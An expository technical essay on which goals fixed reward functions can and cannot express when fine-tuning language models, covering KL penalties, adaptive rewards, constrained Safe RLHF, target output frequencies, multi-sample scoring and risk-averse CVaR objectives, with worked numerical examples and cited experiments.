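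### Where the optimum is not enough

The objective J treats each prompt separately. A designer can set an even split for "write a biography of an engineer" and another for "write a biography of a nurse", but cannot require only that the total across both be even, because no term in J links one prompt to another. J also has a single optimum, so it cannot treat two different policies as equally good. Suppose an agent must use either tabs in all its conversations or spaces in all of them. The designer can write a reward that favours tabs, or one that favours spaces, but not one that accepts both conventions and rejects a mixture.

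An objective can have the right optimum and still rank other policies in the wrong order. As the last formula for J shows, the objective ranks policies by their KL divergence from p*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends J as a measure of training methods for this reason. But a designer may care about a different kind of distance. Suppose the target p* spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women. One policy writes only two biographies, one of each sex, equally often. Its divergence from the target is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Another policy uses all 2,000 biographies but writes about men 90% of the time, and its divergence is 0.37. J therefore ranks the unbalanced policy above the balanced one. That ranking is wrong for a designer who wants only balance between the sexes, though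 it may be right for one who wants variety.

Subramani and colleagues include the general form of this objective, regularised reinforcement learning, among their 17 formalisms. They prove that it can express some orderings that reward machines and outer nonlinear Markov rewards cannot, and that each of those two formalisms can express some orderings that regularised reinforcement learning cannot. So a penalty cannot express every ordering, even though it can make almost any policy optimal.

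Some developers leave the penalty out, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note. The linear limit then applies in full, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves for pass/fail scores. Even a tiny penalty changes which splits between correct answers are optimal. Suppose the reference model gives one correct proof 8% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The optimal split between the two proofs stays at 80/20 as β shrinks towards zero, but when β is exactly zero, every split is optimal.

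In a small test with 100 possible actions, two separate groups of which were rewarded equally, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO kept both groups at every positive β they tried. A real network may do worse because it may be unable to represent the target distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case. Suppose that the best varied policy the network can represent passes 98% of the time at a divergence of 1 from the reference model, while a narrow policy passes every time at a divergence of 3. The narrow policy has the higher J whenever β is below 0.01. A small gain in accuracy can therefore outweigh a large loss of variety, even though the true optimum, which the network cannot reach, would be both accurate and varied. The analysis predicts the direction of this effect but not its size, and it offers one explanation for the mode collapse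 measured in trained models.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that a model trained without a penalty typically still stays close to where it began, because training starts from the reference model and seldom runs to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. That may be true of overall quality, but it is less reassuring for a target frequency, since stopping early limits how far the policy moves but does not determine the mixture it ends with.

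Even with a penalty, training may end well short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple calculated the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at each divergence from the reference model. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. They then compared this limit with the results of GRPO, an older algorithm called PPO, and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N came close to the limit throughout, but GRPO and PPO stayed well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Both models are small by current standards, and the gap may differ for larger ones. But a designer who uses the formula to set a frequency should check that frequency in the trained model.

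The reference model must give every wanted response some probability. This condition is easy to meet in theory, because language models give almost every token a probability above zero. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. If a feature appears in one in a billion of the reference model's responses, then by the formula an advantage of 20.7β would raise it to half of all responses. But training on the scale of Frans and colleagues' experiments would most likely never produce the feature, so the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce.

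### Recomputing the reward as the policy changes

A designer can also state a goal directly as a function F of the outcome distribution P. For the biographies, let w be the share about women and let

F = −(w − 0.5)².

This is highest at an even split. F is also concave, which means that its value for a mixture of two distributions is never lower than the same weighted average of their F values. Many distributional goals are concave, including closeness to a target and variety as measured by entropy.

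No fixed reward makes the even split the only best policy. But at any given moment, a reward can indicate which way to move. If the current share is w, raising it slightly changes F at the rate 1 − 2w. At 10% women, this gives biographies of women an advantage of 0.8. At 80% women, the advantage is −0.6, so the reward now favours men. In general, the reward for response y is the rate at which F changes as y becomes more probable:

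r_P(y) = ∂F/∂P(y).

These rates together form the gradient of F. The ordinary policy-gradient update needs no other change, because by the chain rule the direction that increases F fastest is

∇F = E[r_P(y)·∇ log π(y)],

the same formula as before with r_P as the score. The designer only has to estimate P again and recompute the reward as training continues.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for ordinary Markov decision processes, where the goals are functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. In a tree of contexts, these frequencies determine how often each finished run occurs, and vice versa, so the analysis covers language models with a maximum length. The paper describes training as a game between two players. One sets the reward using the gradient at the average of all the policies so far, and the other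 maximises that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The value of F at the average of the policies converges to the best value, with an error proportional to 1/√K after K rounds.

That guarantee covers the average of the policies, not the last policy. Suppose the second player finds the best policy for each reward exactly, and the first policy writes about women 10% of the time. The reward then favours women, so the second policy writes only about women, and the average rises to 55%. The reward then favours men, so the third policy writes only about men. The average moves to 37%, 53%, 42% and 52% as it approaches 50%, but no policy after the first writes about both sexes. To get the even split, a developer would have to save all the policies and choose one at random for each conversation, or train a new model to imitate their combined output. Small updates avoid these swings because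 the reward changes before the policy has moved far, so a single network can settle near 50%.

#### Why the final reward cannot replace the process

It is tempting to run this process once, save the final reward, and use it to train the next model. Concavity shows what would go wrong. For a concave F and any other distribution Q,

F(Q) ≤ F(P) + Σ r_P(y)·(Q(y) − P(y)).

If P has the highest expected reward under r_P, the sum cannot be positive, so no Q has a higher F. The final reward therefore makes the right policy optimal. But a policy that is optimal under this reward may not be the right one, because another policy can have the same expected reward under r_P as P and a much lower F.

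In the biography example, the final reward is zero for every response, since 1 − 2w is zero at an even split. A new model trained on it could write only about men and still be optimal. A reward saved earlier would be worse. The one from the starting point is higher for women whatever their share, so a model trained on it would never write about men. Zahavy and colleagues prove the general point by showing that every fixed reward has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, while no such policy is optimal for some goals, such as maximum entropy. A frozen reward is safe only when it has exactly one optimal policy, which rules out most goals that need a mixture.

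The KL penalty turns out to work the same way. Treating J as the goal F, its gradient is

r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues describe this very quantity as the standard reward in PPO training with a penalty. It contains the current policy's probabilities, so it is an adaptive reward. At the optimum it equals β·log Z for every response, and a frozen copy of it would be as useless as the zero reward in the biography example.

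A language model can compute the exact probability of any response it writes, so the KL penalty can be calculated without counting responses. An adaptive reward depends on the share of biographies that are about women, which developers have to estimate from samples because it is a sum over a vast number of possible texts. With 32 samples, the standard error is about nine percentage points if the split is nearly even. Estimating a share of one in a thousand takes thousands of samples, or an average over many training steps, during which the policy will have changed.

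*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a particularly simple adaptive reward: divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. If biographies of men and women both earn 1, then at 90/10 the adjusted rewards are 1.1 and 10, and at an even split both are 2. This is the gradient of

F = Σ r(o)·log P(o),

which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The training code has to treat the divisor as a fixed number during each update. Otherwise the probabilities cancel, and every policy that sometimes produces each outcome has the same expected reward. A KL penalty can be added, and then β controls a compromise between these proportions and the reference model's. The designer still has to decide what counts as one outcome. Dividing by the share of each sex balances men and women,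 while dividing by the share of each named scientist would give the most weight to people the model rarely mentions.

### Multipliers, weights and thresholds

Several established methods recompute a reward in this way, though they often adjust only one or two numbers in it. Constraints are the clearest case. Take the four-run example from Bowling and colleagues, where the average second score must not fall below zero. The standard method uses the reward

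usefulness + μ·(second score),

where μ, the multiplier, is a price on the constraint. Training raises μ while the average second score is below zero and lowers it while the average is above zero.

The run RL scores (1, −1) and the run RR scores (0, 1), so their rewards are 1 − μ and μ. If μ is below 0.5, the best policy always chooses RL and breaks the constraint. If μ is above 0.5, the best policy always chooses RR and is never useful. The designer wants an even mixture of the two, which is optimal only at μ = 0.5. But both runs then earn 0.5, so always choosing RL is also optimal. Fixing the reward at μ = 0.5 still rules out the run LR, which scores (0, −1) and earns −0.5, but it doesn't determine the proportions of RL and RR. Zahavy and colleagues extend their game to any set of convex constraints, with the reward-setting player also controlling the multipliers.

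A designer who wants to help whichever group of users the model serves worst can recompute the group weights. The objective is the lowest of the group averages, which is concave, and its gradient puts all the weight on the group currently worst off. As that group improves, another may become the worst off, and the weight then moves to that group.

For CVaR, the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes, the number to recompute is a threshold. Runs that score below it lose reward in proportion to their shortfall, and runs above it gain nothing extra. The guarantee from concavity does not apply here. If one policy always scores 0 and another always scores 1, their average CVaR is 0.5, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of 0 when α is one half. Repeated updates can therefore get stuck. If the current policy always scores 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and a policy that always scores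 1 earns no more reward than the current one.

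## Targets for how often each kind of output appears

A minimum frequency is the simplest goal that no fixed trajectory score can express. Subramani and colleagues use an environment with two possible runs, A and B. The designer wants A to occur at least half the time and has no preference beyond that. A policy that produces A in 50% of runs is therefore as good as one that always produces it, and both are better than one that never does.

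Let p be the probability of A under some policy, and let f be any score. The expected score is

J = f(B) + p·(f(A) − f(B)),

which is a straight line in p. If A scores higher than B, every increase in p raises J, so training pushes the rate of A to 100%. If A scores lower, training pushes the rate to zero. If the scores are equal, J is the same for every policy, including one that never produces A. The goal needs J to be higher at p = 1 than at p = 0, yet equal at p = 1 and p = ½, and no straight line allows that. The designer's preference violates the independence axiom. A is better than B, but if we replace half the runs of each with A, both options meet the target and the preference disappears.

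This gap is harmless on its own, because a designer can score A higher, and a model that always produces A meets the target. The gap matters when A has a drawback. Suppose an assistant should recommend an independent restaurant at least half the time, but users rate chain restaurants slightly higher. The best policy recommends an independent in exactly half of its answers. But under any fixed score, always recommending one of the two kinds scores at least as high as this mix.

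Subramani and colleagues express the goal by averaging rewards over runs and then applying a step function. They give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so the average is p, and the step function equals 1 when p is at least ½. This gives a training algorithm no direction for improvement, because small changes in p almost never change the function's value. Replacing the step function with the smaller of p and ½ makes the goal easier to optimise. The matching adaptive reward for A is 1 while A's rate is below ½, and 0 once it reaches ½.

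### Fitting bonuses to target rates

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, gave designers a direct way to set output frequencies in a pretrained language model. The designer chooses some features φᵢ(x) of a text x, such as whether it mentions a woman, and a target average for each. A target of 1.0 for "is about sports" means that every text must be about sports. A target of 0.5 for "mentions a woman" means that half of them must. Many distributions meet such targets, so the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model a. That distribution is unique and, to any desired precision, has the form

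p(x) ∝ a(x)·exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …).

This is the optimum under a KL penalty, with each λᵢ playing the part of a bonus divided by β. A designer no longer has to work out the bonuses by hand, because an algorithm fits them:

1. Sample a large batch of texts from the original model.
2. Give each text the weight exp(λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …), and compute the weighted average of every feature.
3. Adjust the λs by gradient descent until these averages are close to the targets.

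The formula gives relative weights for finished texts but no next-token probabilities, so the target distribution can't be sampled directly. A second algorithm therefore trains a network to match it. The algorithm draws texts from a proposal model, which is at first the original model, and weights each text by how much more probable it is under the target than under the proposal. It then makes each text more likely under the network, in proportion to that weight. Whenever the network gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal.

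Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia biographies. Each group of rows below is one experiment.

| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
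| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every rate moved in the right direction, but those that had to rise a lot ended well below their targets. Part of the shortfall may come from the fitting step, which ended once the squared error was below 0.01. For a single feature, that allows an error of ten percentage points, so the fitted target may have included only about 40% women. An error of that size can't fully explain why science ended 20 points short in the second experiment, so the network must also have failed to match the fitted target.

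The same paper tested a target distribution as a fixed reward. The target required every text to be very positive, and the reward for each text was its weight in the target. All 10,000 of the trained model's samples were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting local journalism. This is expected, because always producing the text with the highest weight maximizes a linear objective. Ordinary training with a KL penalty did little better. Two sentences made up about 80% of the samples, even though the optimum of that objective is a varied distribution.

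### Limits on an average

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the multiplier method to harmful answers. Annotators compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

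E[r(x,y) − λ·(c(x,y) − d)],

where λ is the multiplier that training adjusts. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that caps λ, so a model could go on breaking the limit if harmful answers earn enough reward.

The average covers all prompts, so the same λ applies to every prompt. This lets a designer limit a total across prompts, which the KL penalty alone does not allow. But it also allows trades between prompts that few designers would accept.

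Safe answers can offset harmful ones because of how the cost model is trained. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below zero. Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, 95 answers to harmless questions have a cost of −1 each, and 5 harmful answers have a cost of +19 each. The average is zero, so the model meets the limit even though one answer in twenty is severely harmful. If training then makes the 95 safe answers more cautious, lowering their cost to −2 each, the other five can become more harmful, up to a cost of +38 each, without exceeding the limit.

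A designer can stop this by using a cost of 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The average cost is then the fraction of answers that are unsafe, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% may be unsafe. But a mild insult then counts as much as instructions for a weapon. Replacing only the negative costs with zero and keeping the rest preserves the differences in severity, though the limit still allows one very harmful answer in place of several mild ones.

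There is evidence of such trades outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluated standard constrained algorithms on control tasks and found that the 10% of episodes with the highest cost often went substantially over a budget set for the mean. For language models, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that a limit on the average is often inadequate where rare, severe harm matters. It proposes instead that, for any level of cost, the trained model should be no more likely to exceed that level than the reference model is. This amounts to a separate rate limit for every level of cost, so safe answers cannot offset severe ones.

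Other successors address different problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a high-confidence test. The test makes the average more trustworthy, but the limit still applies to an average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts DPO to the same problem to reduce the computation needed to train three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

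### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Sample What You Say* that asking for a frequency in the prompt works badly. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The model understood the request. For five of six common families of distributions, it correctly named the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time.

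GRPO seems a natural way to train this skill, since it already works with groups of responses. But one shared score for how well the group matches the target would make every advantage zero. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each response its own reward, which they call the witness advantage:

Aᵢ = 2·(q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

Here q(xᵢ) is the target probability of the outcome that response i gave, and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of the other responses with the same outcome. Suppose the target is a fair coin and 40 of 64 responses are heads. For each heads response, 39 of the other 63 are also heads, so its reward is 2·(0.5 − 0.62) = −0.24. Each tails response gets +0.27. On average, these rewards follow the gradient that shrinks the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target, so this is an adaptive reward of the kind that balanced the biographies. The share excludes response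 i because counting it would push the model towards fewer outcomes. GRPO subtracts the mean, which brings back a little of that push, but with groups of 64 this moves the optimum by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The researchers trained on 80 targets from five families for about one GPU-hour, then tested on 100 targets from five other families. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and subtracted the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

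| Method | Error on new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Model lists probabilities first | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The method removed only 36% of the error on new families, compared with 67% on familiar families with new parameters. On the familiar families, supervised training was more accurate, with an error of 0.094 against 0.161, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. For the biased coin, the share of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target.

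The details of the reward matter, since two simpler versions performed worse. Splitting the responses into four subgroups and scoring each subgroup as a whole did not reduce the median error on most of the training targets. Rewarding only the direction of the mismatch, not its size, worked nearly as well as the full method except where many outcomes were rare. With 64 responses, an outcome with a target of 0.1% appears either too often or not at all, so rewarding direction alone pushes its rate up to about 1.1%.

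In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on survey questions with country-level answer distributions and on draws from an urn. This removed 80–92% of the error on test prompts and 61–72% on a book-preference task the model had never seen. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. This kind of training needs a known target and a list of possible outcomes, and the trained model is very small by current standards.

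### Scoring several samples together

Designers who want variety often have no exact proportions in mind. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score a set of n independent responses to the same prompt with

(average reward) × (number of distinct strategies / n).

A language model acts as judge and groups the responses by their reasoning strategy.

Suppose there are two correct strategies, the model uses the first with probability p, and each set has two responses. A set scores 1 if the strategies differ and ½ if they match, so the expected score is ½ + p(1−p), which is highest at p = ½. No fixed score for single responses has this expected value, because the expected value of such a score is linear in p. The paired score for tabs and spaces is built the same way, but it gives the higher score to responses that match.

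Scoring larger sets of runs can express more complicated goals. For the at-least-half example, a designer could draw 101 runs and give the set a score of 1 if at least 51 of them are A, and 0 otherwise. A policy with a 60% rate of A would score about 0.98 on average, and one with a 40% rate about 0.02. Raising the rate above 60% adds little to the score, so the score comes close to the original goal except near the 50% threshold.

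The training system can use the same responses in many sets. It samples N responses, forms every possible set of n from them, and subtracts the average set score from each set's score. A response's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. Orney and colleagues prove that this gives the correct update on average, up to a constant factor.

The product can reward a wrong response for using a different strategy. Orney and colleagues intend this because they want training to keep exploring strategies that have not yet succeeded. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct and use one strategy, while the eighth is wrong and uses another. With sets of four, an all-correct set scores 1 × ¼ = 0.25, and a set that includes the wrong response scores ¾ × ½ = 0.375. The wrong response therefore gets a positive advantage and the correct ones a slightly negative one.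 But on a problem with only one workable strategy, the best policy under this score gives some wrong answers, so a designer who cares about individual answers has reason to be wary of it.

The experiments compared Poly-EPO with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a bonus for unusual strategies, training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. On six test sets, Poly-EPO improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, by up to 20%. The base model without this training did better than both baselines from as few as 32 attempts. During training, the number of distinct correct strategies fell with plain GRPO, stayed flat with the bonus and rose with Poly-EPO. On two synthetic tasks with unlimited valid solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

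The judge that counted strategies on the mathematics problems also supplied the training signal, so the strategy count favours Poly-EPO. This bias does not affect the solve rates or the separate finding that Poly-EPO's responses diverge from one another earlier in the text. The comparison with the bonus also provides little evidence about expressive limits, because the bonus depends on the model's other samples and so is an adaptive reward too. The two methods differ in how they combine accuracy with variety.

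### Which goals need a frequency

Khalifa and colleagues distinguish rules for each output from requirements on the whole collection of outputs, and only the second kind needs these methods. Many goals that mention a rate are rules for each output. If designers would be satisfied with a model that always gives the response they rate highest, an ordinary score is enough.

Most limits on refusals pass this check. A company may require that its model refuse no more than 2% of harmless requests, but it would prefer 0%. The 2% is a tolerance for mistakes, and a penalty for each wrong refusal expresses the goal. Limits on harmful answers are similar. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes the average-cost limit as a relaxed version of keeping the cost of outputs within a threshold. The multiplier λ still helps find a good balance between helpfulness and harm.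 But taken literally, a limit on the average leaves some harm unpenalized, because λ can fall to zero once the average is low enough.

A rate limit is a real goal when it protects a scarce resource. If human reviewers can handle only 1% of conversations, a model that escalates every doubtful case will overwhelm them, even if each escalation is sensible. A fixed score often comes close to enforcing such a limit. Suppose the benefit of a review is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across conversations. A penalty of 0.99 per escalation then makes it optimal to escalate only the 1% that would benefit most, without randomizing. The penalty is right only for this mix of conversations, so the developer has to raise it if users start to bring harder cases.

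Randomised choices, such as picking which expense claims to audit, do need a mixture of outputs on a single prompt, since a predictable choice would defeat the purpose. But an agent with tools can call a random-number generator, and a verifier can check from the record of the run that the agent followed the result. A fixed trajectory score can express the rule that the agent must follow the result, because the randomness comes from the environment rather than the policy. The same method works for the biographies if a program picks the scientist's sex and adds it to the prompt.

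Whether simulating a population requires a target for how often each reply appears depends on what the user asks for. If the user asks what share of a country holds each opinion, a scorer can compare the model's single answer with survey data. If the user asks the model to reply as one randomly chosen respondent, every plausible reply is acceptable, and the only possible error is in how often each reply appears across many samples. Code can do the sampling when the answers are a short list, but it helps much less when each simulated person has to hold a conversation, because nobody can list the possible conversations with their probabilities.

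Varied recommendations are the clearest remaining case. If a million people ask for a good novel and all get the same one, each answer may be excellent, so scoring answers one at a time cannot reveal the problem. An ordinary score can reward variety within one list of ten books, but variety across readers who send the same request requires a target distribution, a score for sets of answers, or a random draw from a compiled list.

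## Attitudes to risk

A goal can also depend on how much results vary between runs. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a designer prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. The designer could have two different reasons. They may think that 11 points are worth less than twice as much as 5, or they may take the points at face value and care mainly about the worst runs.

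### Bending the score of a run

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, such as the square root, which rises more slowly as the outcome improves. With the square root, the sure 5 has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of √11/2, or about 1.66, so the sure option is better. The gamble would be better only if its top prize exceeded 20.

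A Markov reward cannot in general express risk aversion about total points. Suppose a run has two steps, each step earns 5 points or nothing, there is no discounting, and the agent should maximize the expected square root of its total. The square roots of the possible totals are 0, 2.24 and 3.16, so success at the second step should add 2.24 if the first step failed, but only 0.92 if it succeeded. A Markov reward has to give the same amount in both cases, unless the state records what happened at the first step.

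Skalse and Abate prove a general theorem. Suppose the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order. Then their returns satisfy

G₁(ξ) = b·G₂(ξ) + a, with b > 0.

This is an affine transformation, which changes only the unit and the zero point, so it leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. The theorem rules out the exponential, isoelastic and quadratic utility functions, the most common models of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem needs the condition on the discount factor, but they note that designers nearly always meet it.

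The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate describe an exception for tree-shaped environments where a run stops receiving reward once it reaches a leaf. In these environments, a second reward can be chosen so that its return is any given function of the original return. They consider this exception of little importance because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would not work in a different environment.

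Neither reason matters much for language models. Contexts form a tree in every task, as long as they keep the full history. The training code can add up the points at the end of a run and take the square root without any information about the rest of the tree.

If each response has a fixed score, applying a curve such as the square root doesn't change which response training favours, because the response with the highest score also has the highest square root. The curve can make a difference when one action can have several results, for example because a tool sometimes fails or the tests are hidden. It can also make a difference when the network can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another.

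### Where reward models get their scale

Taking a square root makes sense only if the original points measure something. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other, so the scores measure how often annotators agree.

Suppose annotators prefer a plain answer to a bad one 95% of the time, and an excellent answer to the plain one 73% of the time. The bad, plain and excellent answers then score about 0, 3 and 4. A guaranteed plain answer scores 3, while an even chance of an excellent or a bad one scores 2 on average, so the cautious option has the higher expected reward. If the two percentages are swapped, the scores become about 0, 1 and 4, and the gamble has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1. The annotators expressed no view about gambles in either case. The percentages may only reflect how easy each flaw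 is to see. If the bad answer contains a serious but well-hidden mistake, annotators will often miss it, the gap between the bad and plain scores will be small, and the gamble will have the higher expected reward.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements equal importance. Real datasets also tend to have only one comparison per pair of responses, which cannot show how often people would agree. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the developer's preferred model, because the choices do not show how much a gain on one prompt matters relative to a loss on another. Training makes these trade-offs anyway. In a DPO run they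 tracked on 100 validation examples, the loss rose on 27% of the prompts even though it fell overall.

They address this by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 prices and reported that pricing took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. The researchers then trained a model so that the differences between its scores matched the prices. On held-out pairs, its squared error was 55.92% smaller than that of a model trained on choices alone. Some of this gain may come from the units, since choices alone don't tie a score to an amount of money. But the prices also had a more peaked distribution with thinner tails than the Bradley–Terry model implies.

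A price measures how much a guaranteed improvement is worth, and people can be cautious about risking money too. A designer who wants to learn annotators' attitudes to risk could ask them what chance of getting the excellent answer, with the bad one otherwise, is as good as getting the plain answer for certain. A reply of 80% puts the plain answer at 0.8 on a scale where the bad answer is 0 and the excellent one is 1. A reward model with the wrong curve has a proxy error, because a correct score exists and annotators could help to supply it.

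### Caring about the worst runs

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average. Smaller values of α exclude more of the good outcomes.

With α = 0.5, a sure 1 has a CVaR of 1, while an even chance of 0 or 3 has a CVaR of 0 because its worst half is all zeros. The sure option therefore ranks higher. If half the runs of each option are replaced with a sure 10, the ranking reverses. The first option's CVaR is still 1, because its worst half is all ones. The gamble's CVaR rises to 1.5, because zeros now make up only a quarter of its runs and the worst half also includes the threes.

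This reversal violates the independence axiom, and no fixed score f can reproduce it. Mixing halves the expected score of each option and adds ½·f(10) to both, so their order cannot change.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, build their training method on a standard formula for the CVaR of a score Z:

CVaR(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α)·E[(η − Z)₊] }.

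Here η is an adjustable threshold, and (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which a run falls short of η, or zero if it does not. For any fixed η, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected score, where each run's score is η − (η − Z)₊/α. The table applies two thresholds to the example.

| Option | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Expected score, η = 1 | Expected score, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
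| Even chance of 0 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure 1, mixed with 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble, mixed with 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the threshold is fixed at 1, the sure option ranks higher both before and after mixing, and if it is fixed at 3, the gamble does. CVaR reverses the order only because the best threshold changes with mixing.

A fixed score can still make the right policy optimal. Let η* be the best threshold for the policy with the highest CVaR. That policy's expected score at η* equals its CVaR. Any other policy that scores as well at η* must have a CVaR at least as high, because a policy's CVaR is its maximum expected score over all thresholds. So every policy that is optimal under the score fixed at η* also maximises CVaR. Target rates lack this property. CVaR's only expressivity gap is that no fixed score ranks all policies correctly. The difficulty is finding η*, because training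 that adjusts the policy and the threshold together can get stuck.

### Is it irrational to violate independence?

Defenders of expected utility argue that anyone who violates independence can be led to pay and get nothing in return. This can happen with the numbers above. Suppose an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 will receive 10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent receives whichever option it holds, which at first is the sure 1. Before the toss, the agent would pay 0.1 to exchange the sure 1 for the gamble, because this raises its CVaR from 1 to 1.4. If the coin lands tails, the chance of 10 is gone, and the agent would pay another 0.1 to switch back, because this raises its CVaR from −0.1 to 0.8. It ends with 9.9 after heads or 0.8 after tails, whereas without trading it would have had 10 or 1.

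One reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it. Training on the CVaR of whole runs fits this reply, because it evaluates a policy from the start of each run and never recalculates CVaR after tails. A developer who computed CVaR separately at each turn would reintroduce the inconsistency. Critics object that having made a plan is a poor reason to follow it once the alternative looks better.

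Another argument against CVaR is that developers may run an agent many times. If a developer runs an agent a million times and the results are independent, the total score will be close to a million times the average. Improving the worst tenth of results at the expense of the average then lowers the total. If some results are so bad that good ones cannot make up for them, the developer should give them much lower scores, and the average will then reflect how bad they are.

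Developers seldom know how low those scores should be, however, and the results may not be statistically independent, since one flaw can affect every copy of a model. Both are good practical reasons to emphasise the worst runs, but they do not show that the independence axiom is false. A defender of the axiom can treat the release of a model as one large gamble and assign a utility to each possible result. Whitfill and Slocum assume the axiom, so their proof that enough price data identifies the best model does not apply to a developer who wants to maximise CVaR.

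This dispute matters less for training than its long history suggests, because someone who accepts independence would want a policy that also maximises CVaR if their utility is flat above η* and steep below it.

### Fine-tuning for the worst outcomes

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) updates a model on only the lowest-scoring responses in each batch it generates. A batch contains many prompts, so the lowest scores tend to come from the hardest ones. Training only on failures from the start would leave the model few successes to learn from, so the researchers first fine-tune it on positive examples, then use whole batches, and then steadily shrink the selection to the lowest-scoring fraction α of each batch.

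They tested GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on continuing film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the original model's average sentiment score was −2.61, compared with −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored −1.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −1.11 after the risk-averse version, though these scores come from a single training run. The risk-averse GPT-2 also did better on two tests of avoiding toxic text. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average sentiment score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

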